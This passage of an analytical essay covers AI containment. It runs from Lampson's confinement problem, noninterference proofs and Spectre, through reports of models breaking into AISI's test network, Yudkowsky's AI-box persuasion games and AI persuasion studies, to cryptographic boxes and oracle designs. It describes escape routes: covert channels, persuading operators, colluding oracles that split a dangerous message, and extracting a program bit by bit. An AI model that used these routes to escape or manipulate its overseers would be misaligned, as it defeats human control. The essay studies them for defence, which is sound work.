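The searches also got feedback that a boxed AI would often lack. Thompson's algorithm got a new score every five seconds, so any accidental effect that helped survived into the next generation. A boxed AI trying to signal by radio would usually get no sign that anything had arrived, so it would have to work out from physics and engineering what might get through. It would also normally have no control over individual transistors, although it could choose what computations to run. *The AGI Containment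 Problem* notes that the details of a computation can affect a machine's radio emissions, so cutting the network cable does not close every path.

The experiments do support the argument that a list of possible paths can be incomplete. Lampson's defence requires a complete list, and he doubted that any rigorous method could produce one. Engineers compile the list from a simplified understanding of the machine. A search that responds to the machine's real behaviour is not limited to that understanding, so it can find paths that the list omits.

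An ordinary program can exploit a channel missing from the defender's list only if the program's author knew about that channel. The service in Lampson's example can leak data through the bill or the system load because somebody wrote code to do so. A defender who knows as much as the hostile author is therefore fairly safe, even with an incomplete list. But if the confined program can look for channels itself, it is no longer limited to those its author knew, and a channel that everyone has overlooked becomes dangerous.

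This can be written as a product of two probabilities:

P(leak) = P(the list has a gap) × P(the program finds and uses it, given that there is a gap).

The chance that a box has a usable gap is the same whatever program runs inside it, but the chance of exploiting that gap depends on the program. Suppose, for illustration, that one box in ten has a usable gap. If an ordinary program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting it, the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000. If a capable AI has a 1 in 2 chance, the chance of a leak is 1 in 20.

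### Weaknesses that models find unaided

We can't learn much from two decades-old circuits about how large the second factor is for current AI. Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how OpenAI models performed against its hardest simulated company network. The network's builders had not planted a route in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the security design. The models received an objective and no further help.

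According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

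The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. This mistake made the test easier than it should have been, but it also illustrates the problem with lists, since the people who built the network had left open a path they did not know about.

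AISI told the models to break into a network over its ordinary connections, which is a different task from signalling out of a sealed machine. The result is evidence of ability, and the real containment failures of 2026 are better evidence of what models do without such an instruction. The result still supports the step in the argument that matters most here, because a model working alone found a way through the system that its competent designers and reviewers had not planned.

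### A theory that already covers every program

Lampson's theory covers clever programs too, because he wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", which includes the cleverest one anyone could write. If the list of channels is complete and the supervisor blocks every one of them, the program has no channel to use, however intelligent it is. In the product above, if the first factor is zero, the second doesn't matter. A capable AI makes mistakes in applying the theory more harmful, but it doesn't refute the theory.

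Later researchers also found a more rigorous approach than listing as many leaks as possible. They define security as *noninterference*, meaning that nothing one part of a system does can change what another part observes, unless a stated policy allows it. They prove this by comparing pairs of possible machine states. Suppose that two states differ only in the customer's credit grade, and that the owner's program cannot distinguish them. If it still cannot distinguish them after any single step the machine might take, then it cannot do so after any number of steps, and the grade never reaches the owner, whatever code the service runs.

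Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a property of this kind in 2013 for a working operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor time. The kernel, seL4, consists of 8,830 lines of the programming language C, and it can divide a machine into partitions with fixed rules about which may send information to which. The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious, that the partitions are working together, and that the attacker knows the code of the entire system. The condition that the team proved for each partition *p* goes roughly as follows:

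- Take any two states that look the same to *p* and to the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is to run.
- If the partition now running may send information to *p*, the two states must also look the same to that partition.
- Then, after one step, the two resulting states still look the same to *p*.

A computer checked the entire 27,756-line proof. The proof took about 51 person-months of work, on top of about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel meets its specification.

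The work also uncovered channels, because the proof failed wherever one existed. For example, seL4 destroys an object when a program deletes the last reference to it. The effect of deleting a reference in one partition can therefore depend on whether another partition still holds one, which is enough to carry a bit. This channel resembles the file lock in Lampson's note, and nobody had explicitly considered it, not even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team closed it by requiring a spare copy of every reference that crosses between partitions, stored where no partition can delete it. So there is a rigorous way to find channels of this type, provided they appear in the mathematical model of the machine.

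### What the model of the machine leaves out

The seL4 proof covers storage channels but largely leaves out timing channels, because its model doesn't represent time in detail. A partition could still signal through the processor's shared cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A partition can also run slightly past the end of its turn, and the next one may notice the delay. Murray and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They argue that nobody can fully remove timing channels from ordinary modern hardware, and that the best option is to reduce their capacity to suit the risks of each installation.

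The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, that devices cannot read or write memory directly, and that a few hundred lines of low-level code, the start-up code and the compiler are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the processor instructions produced by the compiler match the kernel's C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove because a chip is a physical object, and a proof can deal only with a description of it.

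Thompson's circuit is a small-scale example of how such an assumption can fail. When he crossed out every cell with no connection to the output, he assumed, much as one would in a noninterference proof, that a cell with no path to the output could not influence it. This was true of the chip's wiring diagram but not of the chip itself, because cells could affect one another in ways the diagram did not include.

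The Spectre flaws, which researchers made public in January 2018, showed the same thing on a far larger scale. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and according to its official description nothing has happened. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, which another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. An attacker could use this to extract data from a correctly written program. Processors had run instructions early in this way for more than two decades, and the flaws affected processors from all the major manufacturers.

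The seL4 theorem had excluded timing and caches from the start, so Spectre did not disprove it, but Spectre did show how many flaws such an exclusion can cover. Experts had known for years that one program could use a shared cache to steal encryption keys from another without its cooperation. With Spectre, they learned that the processor's wrong guesses could also expose data that the other program would never have revealed if its instructions had been carried out as written. People found these flaws in some of the most closely studied machines in the world without the help of a capable AI, so assuming that nothing similar remains would be optimistic.

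### AI on the defenders' side

A designer can also use AI to look for the gaps before putting anything dangerous in the box. AISI has used advanced models to find configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, and got clearer results from the methods in which people did more of the work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some decades old. The company then set up Project Glasswing, which lets technology vendors use the model to find and fix flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Every flaw repaired this way lowers the first factor in the product.

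When a test finds no way out of a box, the strength of that evidence depends on who looked for one. If AISI had tested its network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have seen no successful break-in and might have judged the network secure. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A company that boxes its most capable model has no stronger model to test the box with. It can use a weaker one, which may miss what the boxed model would find, or another copy of the same model, which may not report everything it finds.

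Proofs avoid this difficulty because a small, simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust their author. The main obstacle has been the work of writing them, as the years spent on seL4 show. AI systems that already write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics could greatly reduce that work, especially for software. The proofs would still depend on a description of the hardware, which people would have to test by measuring real machines.

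Some protections work without a complete list of escape paths. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends several layers of defence, arranged so that a program must break the inner layers before it can attack the outer ones, with monitors in the outer layers to raise the alarm. Lampson also expected that a misbehaving program might be caught trying to escape. Nobody was responding to alarms in AISI's test, so it cannot show how well this would work against current models, but a break-in that takes 15 hours gives a defender time to notice.

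Physical barriers can also block a whole class of channels at once. A well-made metal enclosure weakens radio signals even if nobody has worked out which component might act as the aerial, and a separate power supply keeps a machine's electricity use from showing up elsewhere in the building. Such shielding has long existed, mostly for military use. It can't close every channel, though, because every box needs an opening through which the AI's answers reach the operator.

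## The AI-box experiment and persuasion through permitted answers

Lampson's rules do not guard the channel that carries answers to the operator. Lampson named two ways a service can harm a customer even when it cannot reach unauthorised data. It can leak what the customer gave it, or it can fail to "perform as advertised". He set bad performance aside because he saw no general technical solution other than certifying the program, which means checking in advance that it does what its supplier promises.

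An AI that talks its operator into a harmful decision causes the second kind of injury, because the answer itself does the damage. In Lampson's scenario, confinement protects the customer, but a boxed AI's most obvious target is the operator who reads its answers.

Lampson noted that bad performance has the advantage of leaving evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. A customer can use a wrong tax calculation to claim compensation, but only after noticing the error. An operator whom an AI has convinced of something false doesn't know there is an error, so someone else has to read the transcript and disagree with the AI's claim.

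Lampson's customer was also a program, and the wording of a figure doesn't sway a tax program. Software does have weaknesses. Babcock's slides on *The AGI Containment Problem* mention a 2008 flaw in xterm, a program for displaying text, that let specially written text run commands on the reader's computer. Engineers can fix a flaw like that once they know about it, but they can't fix a person's susceptibility to flattery or a clever argument.

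Persuasion could also give a lone boxed AI an outside partner. An operator who comes to sympathise with the AI can carry messages, copy files or watch for signals, filling the role of the owner in Lampson's example.

### Yudkowsky's role-play experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), argued with people who planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly. He replied that the AI could manipulate the people around it no matter how good the digital and physical security was. They said they could not imagine any words that would change their minds, so he offered to play the AI himself.

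Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade another player, the gatekeeper, to let it out of the box. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse whatever the AI said, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let the AI out.

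After these two trials, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future ones. Its main rules were:

- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, such as a payment afterwards.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.
- The AI player decides the result of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply announce one, and both players treat it as real.
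- The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, has the right to do so, and may not consult friends or a committee.
- Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts as a win for the AI.
- Neither player reveals anything but the result unless both agree.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more trials. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his overall record to three wins in five. He stopped there because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

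Justin Corwin ran a larger series of 26 trials with no time limit. He recruited his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. The Alignment Forum's entry reports that both men got out on "many - but not all" occasions, but it gives no count for Corwin.

### What the trials can establish

Yampolskiy objected in *Leakproofing the Singularity* that the experiments were unscientific and that Yudkowsky had explicitly designed them to show that confinement was impossible. The first charge is fair, and Yudkowsky had largely conceded it, calling the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The second is less damaging than it sounds because Yudkowsky was answering people who said that nothing could persuade them, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. Russell and McFadzean had both been wrong to feel sure that they could resist.

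The trials are very weak evidence of how often persuasion would succeed. Yudkowsky won three of five, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were not, and he was an unusually motivated player.

Yudkowsky's two losses are weak evidence that a real operator, with far more than $5,000 at stake, would be harder to persuade. Both came when the gatekeeper had a large sum at risk, but the high-stakes gatekeepers also differed from the first two in their beliefs. Yudkowsky thought they were curious more than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. A gatekeeper with a bet to win also has a reason to refuse however good the fictional argument is, while a real operator might believe that releasing the AI would save lives.

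Other features of the game made the AI player's task easier than a real AI's would be. The gatekeeper was alone, had full authority, could not stop the conversation and had to accept imaginary cures as genuine. The task was also harder in some ways, because the player was only human, usually had only a few hours and could not bribe anyone.

The voluntary-release rule matters most for the comparison with Lampson. Under the protocol, a gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology factory has not lost, even if a real AI could use the factory to escape. Yudkowsky excluded such tricks because he wanted to test whether words alone could change a firm decision. The game therefore leaves out an attack that may be easier, which is to give the operator an answer that seems useful. He suggested a variant in which the AI could also win with this kind of Trojan horse, with a third person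 judging the transcript.

Nobody outside the games can say how the wins came about. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that if he published the transcripts, readers would say that they wouldn't have been convinced. That worry is reasonable, since an argument chosen for one listener may not persuade another. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave way to something that would persuade a working operator or to something that only works in a game. People who train operators also can't learn anything from the cases where gatekeepers gave way.

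### How far current models shift opinions

Researchers now have much better data on persuasion by actual AI systems. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that leading models could outdo people with a financial incentive to persuade. The largest comparison with experts, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

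In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the topics, prepared for three weeks and competed for cash prizes. The table shows the shift each group produced, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

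| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are older than the GPT-6 systems in AISI's network test.

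The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at spotting false claims, since the share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

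An experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also bears on Lampson's point about evidence. They told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Participants whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory had been harmed, yet they rated it as more informative and collaborative than participants it had argued out of one did.

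All these participants had agreed to discuss a set topic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long conversations full of information shift political views most, but left open whether people would put up with them outside a paid survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural setting by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

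Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never with four in ten participants. A boxed AI would have much more opportunity to persuade, because its operator is paid to talk to it and may have to ask about subjects it could gain from misrepresenting, such as its own safety. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present the subject favourably to some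 of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign.

Even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068, so limited opportunity does not fully explain the small effect. A passing remark in a conversation about something else persuades much less than a sustained argument. An operator who asks only about protein structures, and gets answers only about them, is probably fairly safe from this kind of influence.

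### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these experiments tested a trained operator who had to follow a rule while talking to a model. People can change their opinions about basic income easily and without risking their jobs. An operator knows that the AI may be manipulative, has instructions not to release it, and will have to answer for disobeying.

Some studies have measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to professional canvassers. These decisions were real, but they were small, and participants were allowed to make them.

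The petition study also found that how much a model or kind of conversation changed people's support for a petition did not predict how much it changed their likelihood of signing. A model that is good at winning arguments may therefore be no better than another at getting an operator to act, and a test of how well models argue could miss that ability.

A large effect on opinion might have only a modest effect on obedience. If operators' willingness to break a rule follows a bell curve, and one in 1,000 would break it without any persuasion, then a conversation that moved everyone 0.36 standard deviations toward breaking it would raise the figure to about one in 300. That would be alarming for a company with hundreds of operators, but most operators would still obey. The effect size in this rough calculation comes from opinions about basic income, so the calculation only illustrates the difference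 between changing opinions and changing obedience, and does not estimate the risk.

Persuasion can be enough to free an AI when the rule for releasing it depends on the operator's opinion. The rule "Never connect this machine to a network" applies whatever the operator believes. But under the rule "Release the system once you are satisfied that it is safe", an AI that convinces the operator can get out without anyone breaking a rule. Yudkowsky's opponents had proposed this arrangement when they said they would wait for the AI to convince them.

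An operator can also do harm while the AI stays in the box, by acting on its recommendation of a drug, an investment or a change to a security system. Everyone may have followed procedure when this happens. Vinge expected his prisoner to use this kind of "helpful advice". The opinion studies are quite good evidence about such advice, because the operator's job is to decide whether to believe it.

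### Protecting the operator

The simplest safeguard is to give the person who talks to the AI no power to release it. Yudkowsky's protocol assumed that the gatekeeper had both the ability and the right to release the AI, and he noted that with lax security a real AI might instead persuade a night janitor with a phone. A company can ensure that no single employee can connect the machine to anything. This deals well with release but does nothing about bad advice, because someone must be able to act on the answers for them to be useful.

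Requiring several people to agree also helps, though less than multiplying their individual odds suggests. If an AI has an independent one in ten chance of persuading each of three operators, it persuades all three only once in 1,000 attempts. But the chances may not be independent, because the operators may all be reading the same argument. If one conversation in 50 contains an argument that would convince almost anybody, adding operators cannot bring the risk much below one in 50. One variant Yudkowsky suggested was a committee whose members the AI could speak to separately and in secret, which would let it tell each something different.

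Choosing knowledgeable operators may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It may be better to have some reviewers read the transcripts without talking to the AI. The AI cannot ask these reviewers questions, learn what moves them or adapt its argument when they object. The reviewers can also compare what it told different people.

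Such reviewers have an advantage over someone hunting for Lampson's covert channels, because persuasion has to appear in the words that the operator reads. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect a covert campaign by watching for changes in a chatbot's answers to the same questions. Participants in their covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the conspiracy beliefs that their models had created, so a second opinion can still help after an operator has been misled.

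A delay between the conversation and the decision would give persuasion time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few projects could wait that long, and a shorter delay may reduce the effect much less. In the social media experiment, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. The operator would also have to stay away from the AI in the meantime.

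Limiting the exchange also has a measured benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of their models write messages of human length at human speed. This removed the AI's advantage over coached champion debaters, but it reduced the AI's total effect by only about 30%, leaving it as persuasive as they were. Stricter limits, down to answers of a few words, would leave much less room for argument, but they would also rule out most of the questions people want to ask.

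Very short exchanges also have a drawback, because an operator who asks only one question can't learn from experience whether the AI is reliable. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that people followed an AI's advice less over repeated interactions once they had seen that it was unreliable. Repetition helps only if the operator finds out which answers were wrong, and an AI that gave good answers until an important decision came up would earn trust instead.

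Babcock's slides propose judging an answer by what the AI was trying to achieve when it produced it. Output is safer to read if the AI optimised it for a known goal other than persuasion. If a system designs a computer chip by searching for the layout with the shortest wiring, any effect of that layout on an engineer's feelings would be an accident, because the search did not optimise for them. There is no such assurance for an essay by the same system on why the engineer should approve the layout. The slides add that information is safer when the AI controls it less directly. For instance, a thermometer reading from its processor gives the AI less scope for manipulation than its own account of what it has been doing.

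This is a stronger protection than training operators to resist persuasion, because it removes the pressure to persuade. It works only if the goal is known, because a system with a hidden objective could choose among equally short layouts to serve that objective. It also fits current chatbots badly, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer can earn a high rating by sounding convincing.

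Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 conversations and had the chatbot answer each one twice, once with the covert instructions and once with the openly persuasive ones. A separate model that predicts which answers users will prefer scored the covert versions 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training for approval could thus favour persuasion that users don't notice over persuasion that they do. To get the protection Babcock describes, a designer would have to score answers on something that no reader's opinion can affect, such as the length of a wire.

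## Oracles limited to a fixed list of answers

An operator can restrict an AI to a fixed list of answers without being able to choose which one it gives. Lampson's masking rule resembles this because it has the caller decide what leaves the box, but Lampson applied it only to what reaches the owner, not to the result returned to the customer.

### Why masking does not cover the answer

Lampson defined confinement as stopping a program from sending information "to any other program except its caller". A confined tax service can therefore return its figure to the customer unaltered, which isn't a leak because the customer supplied the data. The operator of an AI box also receives an unmasked result and acts on it, so masking the other channels leaves this dangerous one open.

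The rule can't usefully be extended to the AI's answer. A customer can write the bill only because the owner publishes a tariff, and Lampson thought a trusted intermediary could calculate the bill automatically. To mask an answer in the same way, the intermediary would need a published method for deriving the answer from the question, and anyone with that method wouldn't need the AI.

Two weaker kinds of control remain. The operator can set a test that any answer must pass, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very long number may be beyond any computer, but checking them by multiplication is easy. Or the operator can fix a list of possible answers and let the AI choose among them.

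### Chalmers's dilemma and cryptographic boxes

Chalmers (2010) explained in *The Singularity* that some channel has to stay open, because an AI is useful only if it has some effect on people, and even watching it lets information out of its simulated world. A box that leaks nothing is therefore not worth building.

Chalmers also worried about information going in. An AI that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in ways that would make them let it out, even if it never talked to them. He therefore advised designers to tell it as little about people as possible. Large language models don't meet this condition, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. Chalmers thought a simulated world would almost certainly fail to contain a superintelligence, but that it might let people observe earlier systems fairly safely for a time.

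Cryptography can come close to closing every path except the answer. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program on encrypted data without decrypting either. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can read it.

If the encrypted AI could detectably change the machine's heat or radio emissions, an observer could distinguish its encrypted run from an encrypted run of a harmless program, which would mean breaking the encryption. So if the encryption is sound, the AI cannot signal through any side path, including those nobody has thought of, whereas Lampson's supervisor has to pad each channel it knows about. The cryptographic box depends on an unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and on keeping the secret key well away from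 the AI.

In Christiano's scheme, the answer is encrypted along with everything else, and an automatic test examines it in that form. The operators decrypt the test's one-bit verdict, and they decrypt the answer only if it passed. If a problem has a single correct answer that a program can verify, the AI can only supply that answer or withhold it. If many answers would pass, the AI can influence people through which one it chooses. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice carries 10 bits. A proof checker used as the test has the same weakness, because a theorem can have many valid proofs.

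Computing on encrypted data is also slow. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that it takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as computing on unencrypted data. At those rates, a day's computation would take about 3 to 2,700 years.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes a much faster method called secure multi-party computation. It splits the program into random-looking shares and gives them to three computers, so that no single share reveals anything about the program. In the post's demonstration, the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, took about three times as long to run as the ordinary version, with all the shares kept close together. A real box would need computers at separate sites, perhaps a kilometre or more apart, and they would often have to wait for each other's messages. If two of them pooled their shares,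 the secrecy would be lost. Even if the secrecy holds, somebody has to put the result together at the end and use it.

In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) tries to avoid human readers. Several isolated superintelligent systems would write proofs that they are aligned, meaning roughly that their aims fit human ones, and would judge one another's proofs. Negozio expects that very different systems that cannot communicate can agree consistently only on the truth. He does not explain how to build the boxes or make the systems different enough, and systems trained on the same human writing might share the same mistakes. The protocol also ends by releasing a superintelligence, a far larger output than any answer.

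### An approved list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out what a list of permitted answers can and cannot do. They assumed that the box is otherwise perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. They also assumed the worst case for the oracle's intelligence, because a design that is safe then should also be safe in easier cases.

In their model, the oracle receives a question and chooses one output from a set:

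{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

The output *e* is an escape answer, one that would eventually lead people to release the oracle. It might be a brilliant argument, a bribe or a plan with a hidden purpose. Only escaping earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises its reward will always choose *e*. The model assumes that at least one such answer exists and that the oracle can find it, so it requires no estimate of how persuasive AI systems are.

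The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list *L* that the operators have approved, and *e* is not on it. The oracle would still get more reward for *e* but cannot send it.

Suppose the list contains the names of 32 companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They wait a week, rank the companies, and pay the reward

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of names on the list and *r* is the rank of the company that the oracle chose. The best company earns 1, the second-best earns 30/31, or about 0.97, and the worst earns 0. A choice among 32 names carries 5 bits.

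The operators don't need a formula for every question. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently capable oracle could work out what they wanted and how they would judge the result. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement of "better" could be entirely subjective.

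Operators can easily see that a list of company names contains no brilliant argument. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They give no method for making the estimate, and length is a poor guide to danger because a short answer gets most of its meaning from the question. The word "yes" is harmless in reply to "Is this metal magnetic?" but not in reply to "Should we connect you to the internet?" Operators therefore have to approve the list of allowed answers again for each question.

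Limiting an oracle to a fixed list of answers applies Lampson's masking rule about as far as it can be applied to an oracle's answer. Under that rule, the customer determines the message itself. Here the operator determines only the set of possible messages, and the AI chooses from that set.

### Safe answers that are dangerous together

The operators must also reward each answer separately. If an oracle's reward depended on a series of answers, it could give answers that were each harmless but together led to its escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to settle the reward for one answer before asking for the next, and the oracle must optimize only for that reward. Whether training can reliably produce such an oracle is a separate problem.

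Splitting an answer between two oracles doesn't avoid the danger of a longer message. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from 32 approved messages, but together they could produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combined messages that nobody has approved.

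If the operators can check the first half of an answer alone, they can ask the first oracle, check its response, reward it and shut it down before asking the second. But often they can check only the complete answer. Each oracle can then supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the person who reads it lets them out. The design therefore best suits questions that break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

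The same problem can arise with a single oracle and two approved words if an operator asks enough questions. Ten yes/no questions also have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Someone who wanted a computer program could ask whether its first bit is a 1, then whether its second bit is, and so on. After 8,000 questions, they would have a 1,000-character program from the oracle, and the list of approved words would not have restricted what the program contained. To prevent this, a company would have to limit how much its staff learn from the oracle in total and stop them from asking for a longer text piece by piece.

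### Predictions that nobody reads

An oracle can sometimes make a prediction come true by announcing it. If it says that a share will rise, investors may buy the share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question suitable for a low-bandwidth oracle if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it, because the oracle then decides what happens and is rewarded for a correct prediction.

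Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this problem and does not limit the length of the answer. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives a prediction, *o*.
2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the prediction from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
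3. The rest of the time, the oracle receives a reward of zero and is shut down. Only then do people read the prediction.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an oracle that reports the average value it expects. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a prediction of 6 has an expected score of −4, while a prediction of 4 has an expected score of −8.

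The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer under this formula, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the prediction and depends on the prediction only when nobody reads it. The oracle does best by predicting what *F* would be if its prediction stayed secret, which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as *o* = 𝔼(F | E). This meets the condition for safer output in Babcock's slides, because the system optimises its answer for a known goal unrelated to the reader.

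#### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the prediction was public, it influenced investors and customers, so the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the network publicly predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

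The network learned only from the erased cases, where its error fell to zero. It still made errors on the public cases because it was predicting what would happen if nobody heard the prediction. Once it had learned the secret profits perfectly, a profitable company whose prediction was public would always make 30% more than predicted.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would instead predict 10.5 for the same company. That prediction would be exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but only because announcing it had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle is designed to give up this kind of accuracy.

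The network in this experiment had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and could not have manipulated anyone. The result shows what the reward teaches a system to predict, but it is no evidence that a much more capable system trained this way would care only about the reward.

#### What the automatic scorer can judge

The counterfactual oracle suits only questions that a machine can score without human help. The operators have to specify *F* completely and say where the scorer will find its value. They can ask whether a medical treatment will work, but only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure and report the result to the scorer. Even then, the design is safe only if the oracle cannot tamper with the scorer.

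After an erasure, the operators must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer, which would restore the influence that the design is meant to remove.

If one answer in 100 is erased, the operators also need about 50,000 questions to give the oracle 500 scored examples, and they get no answer to those 500 questions. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposed a version in which the erasures happen only in the oracle's internal model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. The operators then see every answer, but the oracle has to predict a situation that never occurs in its records. Holtman also pointed out that some predictions should turn out false because people act on them. Someone who asks about future dangers wants to know what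 would happen without a warning so that they can prevent it.

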